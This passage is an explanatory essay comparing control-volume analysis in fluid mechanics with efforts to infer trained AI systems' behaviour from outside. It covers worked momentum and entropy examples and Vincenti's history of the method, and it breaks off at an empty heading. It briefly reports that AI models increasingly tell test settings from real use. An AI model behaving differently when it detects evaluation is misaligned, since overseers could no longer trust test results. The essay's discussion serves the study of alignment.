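# Control-volume analysis and the search for similar tools in AI alignment

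## What are a control volume, a black box and a trained system?

Control-volume analysis is a method of calculation that engineering students usually learn in their first course on fluid mechanics or thermodynamics. An engineer picks a region of space, measures or specifies what crosses its boundary, and uses this to calculate an overall result, such as the force of water on a pipe bend or the power of a turbine. The calculation does not use the motion of the fluid inside the region.

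AI alignment is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty. An automatic process of adjustment produces the most capable AI systems, and nobody can yet examine the inside of one and predict in general what it will do. That would matter less if researchers could derive some of the important facts from the outside, as reliably as an engineer derives the force on the bend.

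### Counting at the doors

In *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*, a paper on teaching fluid mechanics, Gray (2008) defines a control volume as any region of space that someone mentally isolates from the rest of the universe to solve a problem. The region's boundary is called the control surface. Gray points out that students already know the underlying idea from everyday counting, such as working out the attendance at a sports arena.

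Suppose a concert hall has three doors and is empty at six o'clock. A steward at each door counts the people who go in and out. By eight o'clock the stewards have counted a total of 412 people going in and 37 coming out, so 375 people are in the hall. No steward has looked inside, and the answer is the same whether the audience is sitting or dancing.

The answer depends on every door having a steward and on the fact that people do not appear or vanish during a concert. That second assumption fails for the population of a state, another of Gray's examples, so the count must include births and deaths as well as arrivals and departures. In fluid mechanics, the corresponding facts are physical laws, such as the conservation of mass. Even a careful count at the doors doesn't show where people are inside. The 375 people might be spread comfortably over the floor or crushed against one exit.

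The analyst chooses the boundary. If the stewards stood at the street doors instead, their total would include people in the foyer and the cloakroom. It would be just as correct, but a fire officer who wanted the number in the hall could not use it. The Engineering LibreTexts chapter *System, Property, State, and Process* gives the example of a toy balloon whose neck has come untied. A student who wants to predict the balloon's path could analyse the air that was in it at the start, the space inside the rubber, the rubber alone, or the rubber together with the space inside. The space inside is a control volume, and part of its control surface is an imaginary sheet across the open neck, through which the air escapes. The air that was in the balloon at the start is a fixed quantity of matter, so an analyst who chose it would have to follow it out across the room.

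A force appears in a control-volume calculation only if it acts across the control surface, so a poorly chosen control volume can leave out the force that the reader is supposed to find. Gray complains that this happens in a worked problem in a 1934 textbook based on the lectures of the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl. Gray therefore treats choosing a control volume as an art that students must learn.

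### Black boxes

A black box is a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. *Control Volume (Integral) Technique*, a set of Penn State course notes, says students can treat a control volume as a black box because they want gross properties, such as total power or total heat transfer, not the details inside. The notes contrast this with differential analysis, which solves the equations of motion at every point to obtain the whole flow.

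A control volume is a black box together with a law that holds for any contents the box could have. The law is what makes the control volume useful. Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp lights each of the first ten times someone presses the button. An observer can't conclude anything about the eleventh press without assuming something about the contents, because the box might contain a plain circuit or a counter that cuts the power after ten presses. Without a law that covers both cases, the observer has only a record of past inputs and outputs, and the hope that the pattern continues. An engineer with a control volume can conclude more, because mass, momentum and energy obey the same laws whatever the fluid inside is doing.

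### How training produces a system

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rule, such as a thermostat's rule to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. A trained system is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that an optimisation process has adjusted. Its designers write a formula containing many parameters and a procedure for adjusting them, but do not choose the parameters' values. The usual formula is a neural network, made up of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer.

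The designers give the procedure a loss to minimize, which is a number that measures how far an output is from the one they want. The smallest possible system has a single parameter *w* and multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose the designers want the output 6 for the input 2 and use the squared error as the loss.

- At the start *w* = 1. The output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. It is negative, so raising *w* will lower the loss.
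- The procedure moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, here 0.05, which gives *w* = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76.
- A second step gives *w* = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07.

After enough steps *w* settles very near 3, though nobody typed in a 3.

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are trained with the same loop and have billions of parameters or more. In the first stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next fragment. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter and about 0.69 for a probability of one half. Developers then adjust the model by other means. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, find that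 improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after this initial training. Some of these techniques use a reward, which is a score that training aims to raise rather than lower. The model produces an answer, a human rater or an automatic test scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

Training produces a policy, which is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions or outputs. The language model's policy is learned, but a policy can also be written, like the thermostat's.

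The loss or reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for the designers' goal. A rater's approval stands in for the quality of an answer, and a passed test for working software. The adjustment procedure responds only to the proxy, so where the proxy and the goal differ, it adjusts the system to do better on the proxy.

Even a perfect score on the proxy does not determine which rule a system has learned. In the example above, multiplying by 3, adding 4 and always outputting 6 all turn 2 into 6. All three rules have zero loss on the one training example, but for the input 10 they give 30, 14 and 6. The designers got multiplication because their formula allowed nothing else. A large neural network allows an enormous range of rules, and even many training examples cover only some of the inputs it will receive. Alignment can therefore fail because the proxy was bad, or because the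 learned policy fits the proxy in training and does something else afterwards.

### Why the parameters do not explain the behaviour

A trained system is an unusual black box because its contents are not hidden from its developers. They have every parameter on disk and can compute exactly what the network will do for any given input. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The interpretability gap is their term for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

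A designer wants to establish statements about all of a trained system's inputs, or about some large class of them, for example that the system never helps with a certain kind of request. Computing outputs one at a time will not do this, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different inputs that are only ten fragments long, and real inputs run to thousands of fragments. The parameters determine whether such a statement is true, just as the position and velocity of every water molecule in a pipe would determine the force on the bend, but nobody can read the answer directly from either list.

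Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts with understandable functions. It has had successes, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest evidence comes from fairly narrow tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers traced this ability to a small circuit where some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

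That is far from an account of everything a large model does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that if researchers divide a network into the wrong parts, even perfect descriptions of those parts will not explain the whole. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and has explained much less about how and why they form. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, say it is unclear whether its current approaches are sufficient for the failures that matter most to safety. A full account may still be possible, but there isn't one now, and developers are releasing systems without it.

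Developers also test the system from outside. The problem with the button and the lamp is worse here, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A record of good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere than its length suggests.

### Vincenti and the tools of engineers

Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) was an American aeronautical engineer who researched supersonic wings in the 1940s and later became a historian of technology at Stanford University. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he used cases from aviation history, including control-volume analysis, to argue that engineers produce knowledge of their own as well as applying what they learn from scientists.

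The book sorts the knowledge that engineers use in design into six categories. In the summary by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, they are:

1. fundamental design concepts, meaning how a kind of device works and what arrangement it normally has;
2. criteria and specifications, the targets that a design has to meet;
3. theoretical tools, the mathematics, physical theories and concepts with which engineers reason and calculate;
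4. quantitative data, both measurements of how things are and values for how they should be;
5. practical considerations, such as what follows from the way people will manufacture, use or maintain the thing;
6. design instrumentalities, the procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgement that designers rely on.

Vincenti classed control-volume analysis as a theoretical tool, which is a broad category. Structure magazine (2014) describes theoretical tools as formulas or schemes of calculation, which may rest on nature or mainly on past success. Stacey and colleagues note that the category even includes assumptions that engineers know are wrong but use for convenience. Engineering LibreTexts' *Preface* reproduces a passage in which Vincenti credits control-volume analysis with providing "an explicit method of bookkeeping for the various flow quantities".

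Stacey and colleagues argue that methods, the explicit procedures that one engineer can teach another, fit none of the scheme's six categories and need a seventh. Control-volume analysis seems to fall on both sides of this division. Its equations are clearly a theoretical tool, while Gray's art of choosing the region looks more like know-how. Anyone building a counterpart for AI would probably need both.

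Engineers also judge a theory differently from scientists. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, compares an engineer's use of theory to the use of a wind tunnel, because both show how a design will perform before anyone builds it. His own research showed that a theory can mislead. A 1946 theory that ignored friction in the air predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag at supersonic speed if its thickest line lay well forward. Vincenti's group tested one wing with that line 20 percent of the way back from the leading edge and another with it at 50 percent, and the first had higher drag. Its forward line had made the airflow turbulent over about three quarters of the wing, compared with about one quarter on the other, and the extra friction from the turbulence was enough to reverse the predicted ranking.

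### The question for alignment

Control-volume analysis leaves out far more than that theory did. It ignores the whole interior, which works because conservation laws hold whatever the interior contains. Drawing a boundary around a trained system is easy. The boundary could enclose the network alone, with text going in and text coming out, or the network together with the software it operates. It could also enclose the training process, which takes in data and a loss and puts out parameters. Finding a counterpart to the conservation law is much harder. A mathematical theorem might serve, or a limit on how far training can move a policy, or some known feature of the task. The question is which facts about a trained system an analyst can derive from its boundary, and from what laws. An answer has to specify what the analyst must know at the boundary, what follows from it, and when the inference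 fails.

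## How can a force or a loss be calculated without knowing the flow inside?

An engineer who wants to learn about a flow from its boundary starts with a balance, which is the rule the stewards at the concert hall were using. The amount of something inside a control volume changes by what enters, minus what leaves, plus what comes into being inside. In symbols, with every rate measured per second,

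d*B*/d*t* = *I* − *O* + *C*

Here *B* is the amount inside, *I* and *O* are the rates at which it enters and leaves, and *C* is the net rate of creation, which is negative when more is destroyed than created. In the hall, *B* was the size of the audience and *C* was zero.

*B* must be a quantity that adds up over the parts of the region, such as mass, energy or number of people. Temperature does not qualify, because a room whose two halves are each at 20 degrees is at 20 degrees, not 40.

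### A balance is not yet a law

Gray calls the balance a statement of logical necessity, so it needs no justification from physics. The earliest version he knows of is in Reynolds (1903), a theory of the universe that Gray considers ambitious but incorrect. Osborne Reynolds made the balance his Axiom I, under the heading "The General Equations of Motion of any Entity". The axiom has lasted longer than the theory because it doesn't depend on how the universe works.

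For the same reason, a balance on its own predicts very little. Gray gives the example of ozone in a factory building. Electric arcs and ultraviolet lamps create ozone, chemical reactions can create or destroy it, and air carries it through doors and vents. Some also diffuses through the walls, and somebody might bring in a tank of it.

Suppose the ventilation brings in clean air and blows out 2,000 cubic metres an hour, each containing 0.1 milligrams of ozone, and the level in the building is steady. Then 200 milligrams leave every hour, and if there are no other routes, the factory must be creating 200 milligrams an hour, net of whatever breaks down. But this *C* is only the value needed to balance the measured flows, so it can't be used to predict the level after a second welding bay opens. That would require knowing how much ozone an arc makes and how fast ozone decays.

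A conservation law gives the value of *C* without relying on the balance. For mass, *C* is zero, whatever the fluid is and however it moves. The engineer can then solve the balance for an unknown quantity, such as an unmeasured outflow.

### Four questions about each quantity

Donald Richards wrote his Engineering LibreTexts textbook for second-year students at the Rose-Hulman engineering school, and he organised it around balances. Before using any quantity, the student answers four accounting questions:

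1. What is the quantity?
2. How can a system store it?
3. How can it cross the system's boundary?
4. How can the system generate or consume it inside?

The book applies the questions to mass, electric charge, linear momentum, angular momentum, energy and entropy. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do work. The answers for the four quantities that matter in this section are given below.

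| Quantity | How the region stores it | How it crosses the surface | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | As matter | With the flow | Nothing creates or destroys it |
| Momentum | As moving matter | With the flow, and through forces from outside | Forces between the contents cancel |
| Energy | As motion, height and internal energy | With the flow, as work and as heat | It changes form but the total stays the same |
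| Entropy | In the state of the matter | With the flow and with heat | Friction and mixing produce it, and nothing destroys it |

Textbooks disagree about the wording for momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity. Gray writes that forces create momentum. Richards counts momentum among the conserved quantities, so an outside force is a way for momentum to enter the control volume. Sonin (2003), in the MIT course notes *Fundamental Laws of Motion for Particles, Material Volumes, and Control Volumes*, calls the usual term "conservation equation" a bit of a misnomer because, among mass, momentum, energy and entropy, only mass is actually conserved.

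This disagreement is mostly about how to classify a force, and all three end up with the same equation. The equation rests on Newton's third law. When one parcel of water inside the control volume pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard, and the two pushes cancel when the engineer adds up the forces. Only forces from outside can change the total, however violent the motion inside, so the engineer can ignore the interior.

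### The steady momentum equation

A stream that delivers *ṁ* kilograms per second at velocity *V* carries momentum at the rate *ṁV*, which has the units of a force. If a fixed control volume has one inlet and one outlet, and nothing inside it changes with time, the balance for momentum becomes

*F* = *ṁ*(*V*<sub>out</sub> − *V*<sub>in</sub>)

where *F* is the total force from outside on the contents. It includes pressure and friction on the control surface, and gravity, which pulls on the contents directly. Force and velocity have directions, so the engineer applies the equation to one direction at a time.

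In steady flow, the momentum stored inside the pipe does not change, so the engineer does not need to know its value. While a valve is closing, the stored momentum does change, and the engineer would have to know how fast, which depends on the flow inside.

### A water jet strikes a plate

A horizontal jet of water with a cross-section of 5 square centimetres hits a flat upright plate at 20 metres per second and spreads out sideways. Daniel Bernoulli solved a problem like this in 1738.

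The control volume is a box around the place where the water spreads. One face cuts across the jet before it reaches the plate, another runs along the plate on the water side, and the remaining faces cut the sheet of water as it leaves. The jet's area of five square centimetres is 0.0005 square metres, and a cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, so at 20 metres per second the jet delivers 1,000 × 0.0005 × 20 = 10 kilograms per second. It carries in momentum towards the plate at a rate of 10 × 20 = 200 newtons. The departing water moves parallel to the plate and carries none of that momentum out. The plate must therefore push the water back with 200 newtons, and the water pushes the plate just as hard. In general, the force is density × area × speed squared.

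Several of the inputs, such as the assumption that the jet was steady and had the same speed across its width, did not come from Newton's laws. The calculation also ignored air pressure. Stern (2013), in *Mechanics of Fluids and Transport Processes*, justifies this by noting that a jet emerging into the atmosphere must be at atmospheric pressure, and that constant pressure over a closed surface produces no net force. The engineer can therefore count only pressure above atmospheric.

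The direction of the outflow is another input, and the plate's shape affects the calculated force only through it. If a curved bucket replaced the plate and turned the water straight back at 20 metres per second, the force would be 400 newtons.

The momentum balance gives the total force on the plate without anyone measuring the area the water presses on. That area is wider than the jet, so multiplying the pressure at the centre of the plate by the jet's area gives too small a force. The water stops at the centre, where the pressure rises to 200,000 pascals above atmospheric. Over the jet's 5 square centimetres, that pressure would produce 100 newtons, half the correct force. The momentum balance doesn't give the variation in pressure across the plate, so it can't be used to predict whether the jet will dent a thin one.

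### A pipe suddenly widens

Water flows at 4 metres per second along a pipe that abruptly doubles in diameter. The wide part has four times the area, so the water there slows to 1 metre per second.

In MIT's *Sudden expansion in pipe*, a student problem, water flows from a narrow pipe into a wider one as a jet surrounded by nearly stagnant, recirculating fluid. Turbulence mixes the two until the speed is roughly uniform again. Nobody has a simple formula for the eddies, but the engineer wants to know how much useful energy they waste.

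The control volume starts at the step and ends downstream of the mixing. Call the pressures at its two ends *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the areas *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and the speeds *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>. Three forces act on the water along the pipe:

- the water behind pushes it forward with *p*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>;
- the ring-shaped face of the step also pushes it forward, with a force of *p*<sub>1</sub>(*A*<sub>2</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>) if the pressure there equals the pressure in the narrow pipe;
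- the water ahead pushes it back with *p*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub>.

University of Sydney's *Momentum Equation* (2005) adds these up to (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*A*<sub>2</sub> and sets the sum equal to the change in momentum flow. Since the same mass passes both ends, the result simplifies to

*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> = density × *V*<sub>2</sub>(*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>) = 1,000 × 1 × 3 = 3,000 pascals

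Bernoulli's equation gives the pressure rise that the water would have had if nothing were wasted. It applies to steady flow of constant density without friction, and at a fixed height it makes pressure plus half the density times the speed squared constant along the stream. Here it gives ½ × 1,000 × (4² − 1²) = 7,500 pascals. The difference of 4,500 pascals corresponds to 4.5 joules for each kilogram of water, and the algebra reduces to

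loss per kilogram = (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>)²/2 = (4 − 1)²/2 = 4.5 joules

Engineers call this the Borda–Carnot loss. The lost energy becomes heat and warms the water by about a thousandth of a degree, so the loss would be hard to measure with a thermometer.

Each kilogram of fluid loses 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. Conservation of energy requires this energy to become some mixture of pressure and heat, but doesn't determine how much becomes each. The momentum balance shows that 3 joules go into pressure, so the remaining 4.5 joules must become heat.

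The weakest step is the pressure on the ring, which has to be assumed because no conservation law gives it. Thermopedia's *Enlargement, Flow and Pressure Change in* says the assumption holds "with reasonable accuracy" for an abrupt widening. If the pipe widens through a gentle cone, the walls push on the water with an unknown force, so the momentum balance cannot be solved. The engineer then needs a theory of how the slow layer of fluid next to the wall grows.

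The assumption can also fail at an abrupt step. Thermopedia reports that, for mixtures of gas and liquid, the equivalent model predicted the pressure change poorly, while a later model that allowed for a different pressure on the ring, among other changes, predicted it well. Both models used the same momentum law, so the error came from the assumptions engineers had added to it.

Choosing where to put the downstream face also requires some knowledge of the flow inside. Thermopedia says the recirculating region is about three wide-pipe diameters long, and the face has to be beyond that for the speed to be nearly uniform. The MIT problem also neglects friction on the wall. That seems safe, since ordinary pipe friction at 1 metre per second over three diameters would lower the pressure by roughly 30 pascals, compared with a pressure rise of 3,000.

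### Air passes through a propeller

An aircraft flies at 50 metres per second with a propeller that sweeps a disc of 5 square metres. Far behind the propeller, the air in its wake moves backwards at 60 metres per second relative to the aircraft. The air's density is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre.

Robert Froude's momentum theory of 1889 treats the propeller as a disc that pushes air backwards. MIT's *Performance of Propellers* lists the simplifications in the modern version: the flow is steady, the air has constant density, the propeller does not make it spin, and the blades act as a thin disc across which the pressure jumps but the speed does not. The control surface is far enough away for the pressure on it to be the same everywhere, so the only net force on the air is the propeller's push.

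To find the mass flow, the engineer needs the speed of the air at the disc. NASA's *Propeller Thrust* obtains it by writing the thrust in two ways. By the momentum balance, the thrust is the mass flow times the increase in speed from 50 to 60. It is also the pressure jump times the area of the disc, and Bernoulli's equation gives the jump if the engineer applies it separately to the air ahead and the air behind. It does not hold across the disc, where the engine is adding energy. The two expressions agree only if the speed at the disc is the average of the speeds far ahead and far behind, which is 55 metres per second. The rest is arithmetic:

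- the mass flow is 1.2 × 5 × 55 = 330 kilograms per second;
- the thrust is 330 × (60 − 50) = 3,300 newtons;
- the useful power, thrust times flight speed, is 3,300 × 50 = 165 kilowatts;
- the power that goes into the air is ½ × 330 × (60² − 50²) = 181.5 kilowatts;
- the efficiency is 165/181.5, or about 91 percent.

The missing 9 percent is kinetic energy left in the wake. No choice of blades can recover it, because the propeller gets its thrust by speeding up the air. Most of what the theory ignores, such as spin in the wake and friction on the blades, increases the power needed, so 91 percent is an upper limit. MIT says a real propeller generally needs about 15 percent more power than the ideal. Here that would be 209 kilowatts, giving an efficiency of 79 percent, which is close to the typical peak of around 80 percent that MIT gives.

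The ceiling applies to an open disc of this size producing this thrust at this speed. A disc of 10 square metres could produce the same 3,300 newtons with a wake of about 55 metres per second, and its ceiling would be 95 percent. A duct around the propeller changes the relation between the speeds at the disc and in the wake, so it would require a new calculation. A designer can use results like these to choose a diameter before designing the blades.

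This calculation can't be used to design the blade, because momentum theory assumes the 60 metres per second and doesn't show which blades would achieve it. Designing the blade requires the details of the flow that the control volume let the engineer skip. As NASA explains, the tip of a blade moves faster than its root, so propeller makers twist the blade to keep it efficient along its length. To work out the twist, the engineer has to divide the blade into short pieces and calculate the lift and drag on each one. MIT notes that this is difficult because the blades leave a complicated spiral of air behind them, which alters the flow they meet.

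### More unknowns than equations

Sonin points out that the laws for mass, momentum, energy and entropy are completely general but contain more unknowns than equations. To get an answer, the engineer has to add material properties, further physical laws, or approximations, as happened in these cases.

The most common approximation is that speed is uniform across the inlet and outlet, and Sonin warns that the balances do not determine how speed varies across an opening. When a thick fluid flows slowly through a long pipe, it moves much faster in the middle than near the wall, and the stream carries a third more momentum than a uniform one with the same average speed. In ordinary turbulent flow, the difference is only a few percent. Sonin's procedure therefore ends with a check that the solution is consistent with the approximations.

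### Entropy gives a limit

The second law of thermodynamics gives only the sign of the creation term for entropy. Friction, mixing and similar processes create entropy, and nothing destroys it, so the entropy inside the control volume rises by at least as much as the flow and the heat bring in. Sonin considers this inequality less useful in dynamics than the other laws because it gives a bound instead of a value, but says it can rule out solutions that the other laws allow.

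Suppose the water in the widening pipe ran backwards, from the wide part into the narrow part, with the same speeds and pressures at every point of the control surface. The mass balance would still hold. So would the momentum balance, because reversing a stream does not change the force associated with it. Each kilogram of water would now gain 4.5 joules of pressure and kinetic energy combined, and the energy balance would also hold if the water cooled by a thousandth of a degree.

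Water doesn't do this. If no heat passes through the pipe wall, the entropy of each kilogram would have to fall by about 0.015 joules per degree, which the second law forbids. The pressure on the ring must therefore be different when water enters a narrow pipe, and an engineer who assumed otherwise would get an impossible result. The engineer could use the second law to detect this mistake, but not to calculate the loss of 4.5 joules in the original flow, because a loss of 2 joules or 6 would also satisfy it.

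### Choosing the surface

The engineer also has to place the surface so that the unknown force acts across it. The 1934 textbook problem that Gray criticised did not do this. UCF's *Control Volume Analysis* compares a control volume to a free-body diagram, a sketch of an object separated from its surroundings that shows every force acting on it.

Suppose the water jet, its tank and pump, and the plate are all mounted on one trolley, and an engineer draws the control surface around the whole trolley. The water starts at rest in the tank and leaves sideways, so no momentum crosses the surface in the direction of the jet. The net force in that direction is therefore zero, which correctly explains why the trolley stays put. But the bolts that hold the plate still carry 200 newtons. The calculation leaves this force out because it is now internal, and the recoil of the nozzle cancels it. To find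 it, the engineer has to move the surface so that it passes between the water and the plate or cuts through the bolts.

A well-placed control surface can make it possible to calculate a force without knowing the details inside. In a worked problem from Georgia Tech, the task is to find the force on a ship as water jets out of it through a pipe. The control volume is a tank and pipe "of unknown shape", with the pipe's exit as the only opening. Its surface follows the walls where the water pushes on the ship, so the force appears in the momentum balance.

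Sonin advises placing the control surface where the engineer knows the conditions or can deduce them. Where the surface follows the boundary between a fluid and a solid, the engineer must decide which side of the boundary it is on, because density and velocity can differ between the two.

The surface also has to be closed, and it is easy to forget part of it. One of UCF's examples infers the drag on a wing from speeds measured in its wake, with a reminder to conserve mass. Suppose a box 1 metre wide and 0.1 metres high surrounds a piece of wing in air moving at 50 metres per second. Behind the wing, the air fills the same height but moves at 45 metres per second, and the pressure has returned to normal. Momentum enters the front at 300 newtons and leaves the back at 243, a difference of 57 newtons. Some air also leaves through the top and bottom, because 6 kilograms enter each second and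 only 5.4 leave at the back. The other 0.6 kilograms leave at about 50 metres per second and carry away 30 newtons of momentum, so the drag is 27 newtons. An engineer who ignored the top and bottom would calculate 57 newtons, about twice the actual drag.

### From one large volume to many small ones

Finding details of the flow inside, such as the pressure at each point on a wing, requires differential analysis. Its equations usually take more computation to solve, according to Embry-Riddle's *Equations of Fluid Motion*.

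The same balance leads to those equations. The engineer applies it to a tiny box, writes the difference between what enters one face and what leaves the opposite face, divides by the box's volume, and lets the box shrink to a point. The differences become rates of change from place to place, and the balance becomes a differential equation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe momentum at every point in a viscous fluid. Gray notes that textbooks usually derive them this way, though they seldom name the principle.

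Computers cannot handle infinitely many points, so many flow programs use small boxes instead of shrinking the box to a point. In the finite-volume method, a program divides the region into small cells, perhaps millions of them, and keeps a balance for each. It estimates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses each face in a short time step, updates the totals in each cell, and repeats.

A program tracks the dye in three cells in a row, which start with 8, 4 and 0 grams. In one step it estimates that 2 grams move from the first cell to the second and 1 gram from the second to the third. The cells now contain 6, 5 and 1 grams, and the total is still 12. If the true movements were 3 grams and 2 grams, the cells should contain 5, 5 and 2. The program has put some of the dye in the wrong cells, but it has not lost any, because it adds the same amount to one cell as it subtracts from its neighbour.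 A correct total is therefore no evidence that the program has calculated the flow inside correctly.

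## Why did engineers develop control-volume analysis when physicists did not?

The laws behind a control-volume calculation come from physics. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and physicists had formulated the first and second laws of thermodynamics by the 1850s. But the method of applying them to a chosen region developed in engineering schools in the twentieth century, and physicists mostly did without it. Vincenti tried to explain why in a 1982 article, *Control-Volume Analysis: A Difference in Thinking between Engineering and Physics*, and again in chapter 4 of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He divided the history into four phases, which Gray summarises.

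### From Bernoulli to the textbooks

Before about 1910, people used control volumes occasionally, usually without saying so. Bernoulli's 1738 analysis of a jet striking a plate is one of the earliest and clearest cases. Leonhard Euler analysed a turbine this way in 1754, Jean-Charles de Borda studied the narrowing of a jet in 1766, and Froude published his propeller theory in 1889. Engineering textbooks printed such solutions but never discussed the method systematically. A student could learn to find the force of a jet on a plate without realising that the same steps would give the thrust of a propeller.

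Vincenti called the years from 1910 to about 1945 the period of synthesis and dissemination, and gave Ludwig Prandtl and his students much of the credit. The earliest paper he cited is Theodore von Kármán's 1912 analysis of the trail of vortices behind a blunt body. In 1913 Prandtl published a handbook article that applied control volumes explicitly to a collection of problems, though he did not write out a momentum equation for a control volume. He developed the idea further in his lectures at the University of Göttingen, which his assistant Oskar Tietjens turned into two books. The books appeared in English in 1934 and applied the method to ten problems, including the force on a pipe bend. Their equations covered only steady flow through a fixed region, and every problem involved a fluid of constant density.

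Those limits excluded much of high-speed flight, where air density changes greatly. According to Vincenti, engineering professors at MIT did most of the American work of generalising the method from 1945 to about 1955. Hunsaker and Rightmire's 1947 textbook contained control-volume equations for mass, momentum and energy, although Gray notes that the rest of the book made little use of them. In 1953 Ascher Shapiro derived the equations for gases of varying density and stated similar ones for angular momentum and entropy.

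Vincenti cited few works from the last phase, when the method spread through teaching and practice, so Gray traced that phase through textbooks. In 1962 Irving Shames derived one equation for an unspecified quantity and then substituted mass, momentum and energy into it. He also covered control volumes that accelerate, such as one drawn around a rocket. A 1965 thermodynamics book by Van Wylen and Sonntag extended the method to control volumes that change shape, such as the space behind a moving piston. Arthur Hansen did the same for fluid mechanics in 1967, 229 years after Bernoulli's solution, and Gray finds no significant advance in this line of textbooks since then.

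### Why Vincenti thought the method belonged to engineering

Vincenti began his argument by observing that physics textbooks contained the conservation laws but not the control-volume method. He gave the example of a textbook that included control volumes when it was meant for both engineers and physicists, but dropped them in a later edition for physicists alone. Whoever revised the book had the earlier edition to work from, so ignorance of the method cannot explain the omission.

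He attributes the difference to the two groups' goals. In a passage reproduced by Engineering LibreTexts, he writes that engineers "must predict the performance of the objects they design". An engineer choosing bolts for a pipe bend needs to know the total force on the bend, which control-volume analysis gives. A physicist studying turbulence wants to understand the eddies and has little use for a method that ignores them.

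A gifted analyst like Froude could find the right region for a new problem by insight, but many designers had to solve such problems, and most could not rely on insight. Vincenti thought that an explicit bookkeeping procedure let many ordinary engineers solve them. It also changed how they organised their knowledge. An engineer who starts from the physical laws is more likely, Vincenti says, to recognise a control-volume problem "in an unfamiliar disguise" than one who knows only a list of solved problems and has to find one that resembles the new case.

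This was one of his reasons for saying that engineers produce knowledge of their own. He made a similar point about the Britannia Bridge, a nineteenth-century railway bridge in Wales made of iron tubes. According to the Society for the History of Technology, he held that the project had produced engineering knowledge that was quite different from the results of scientific investigation and that later proved useful in building all-metal aircraft.

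The control-volume case is good evidence that designers' needs can shape a theory, but weaker evidence that those needs were enough to produce one. Builders of turbines and ships wanted to predict performance throughout the nineteenth century, and for most of that time they had the necessary mechanics, yet nobody set out the general method. The people who eventually did were mostly professors. Prandtl developed it in his lectures, and the MIT group put it into textbooks. Their immediate reason may have been the need to teach a growing number of students, which would fit Vincenti's point about ordinary engineers better than his point about design.

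### The Reynolds transport theorem

Gray's research complicates this picture, because some of the theory in engineering textbooks seems to have little to do with design. Most American textbooks on fluid mechanics now derive the control-volume equations from a result called the Reynolds transport theorem. Their reason is that Newton's second law, in its usual form, describes a fixed quantity of matter, while the matter in a control volume keeps changing. The theorem translates between the two:

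rate of change for the fixed matter = rate of change inside the control volume + outflow − inflow

Suppose a tank contains 100 kilograms of water, and each second 3 kilograms flow in and 1 kilogram flows out. To use the theorem, an engineer imagines dyeing the 100 kilograms in the tank now. A second later, if none of the new water has left, 99 kilograms of dyed water are in the tank and 1 kilogram is outside. The mass of the dyed water has not changed, so the left side of the equation is zero. The right side is the rate of change inside the tank, plus 1, minus 3, so the tank must be gaining 2 kilograms a second.

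The balance gives the same answer without the dye: 3 kilograms enter, 1 leaves and none is created. Gray accepts the theorem and finds it reassuring that a proof connects the two descriptions. But he considers it a difficult way to derive equations that students can write down directly, and points out that generations of engineers learned fluid mechanics without it.

The theorem also seems to be misnamed. In a 1960 monograph, Truesdell and Toupin credited it to Reynolds's 1903 book. Gray found the balance in that book, but no equation equivalent to the theorem.

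Gray connects the theorem's spread to the engineering science movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which valued rigour and generality. Karl Brenkert, who in 1960 published the first introductory fluid mechanics textbook of that period to use the theorem, promised "a minimum of attention to practical applications" in its preface. A theory's presence in an engineering textbook is therefore poor evidence that designers asked for it. This does not refute Vincenti, since engineers could need control volumes without needing this way of deriving the equations. Sonin's notes on MIT OpenCourseWare still take the longer route, beginning with volumes that move with the fluid, and refer students to Vincenti's chapter for the history.

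Chemical engineers designed equipment and relied on the same laws as other engineers, but they took the shorter route of applying the balance directly to the control volume. Gray lists five of their textbooks, published between 1970 and 2001, that do this. He suggests that the approach suits their work, which often involves several substances and a mixture of liquids and gases. In a reactor that turns one substance into another, the creation term for each substance is usually not zero, so an equation with an explicit creation term is convenient. Chemical engineering students also often miss the general engineering courses, so their different approach could survive.

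### Do physicists think differently?

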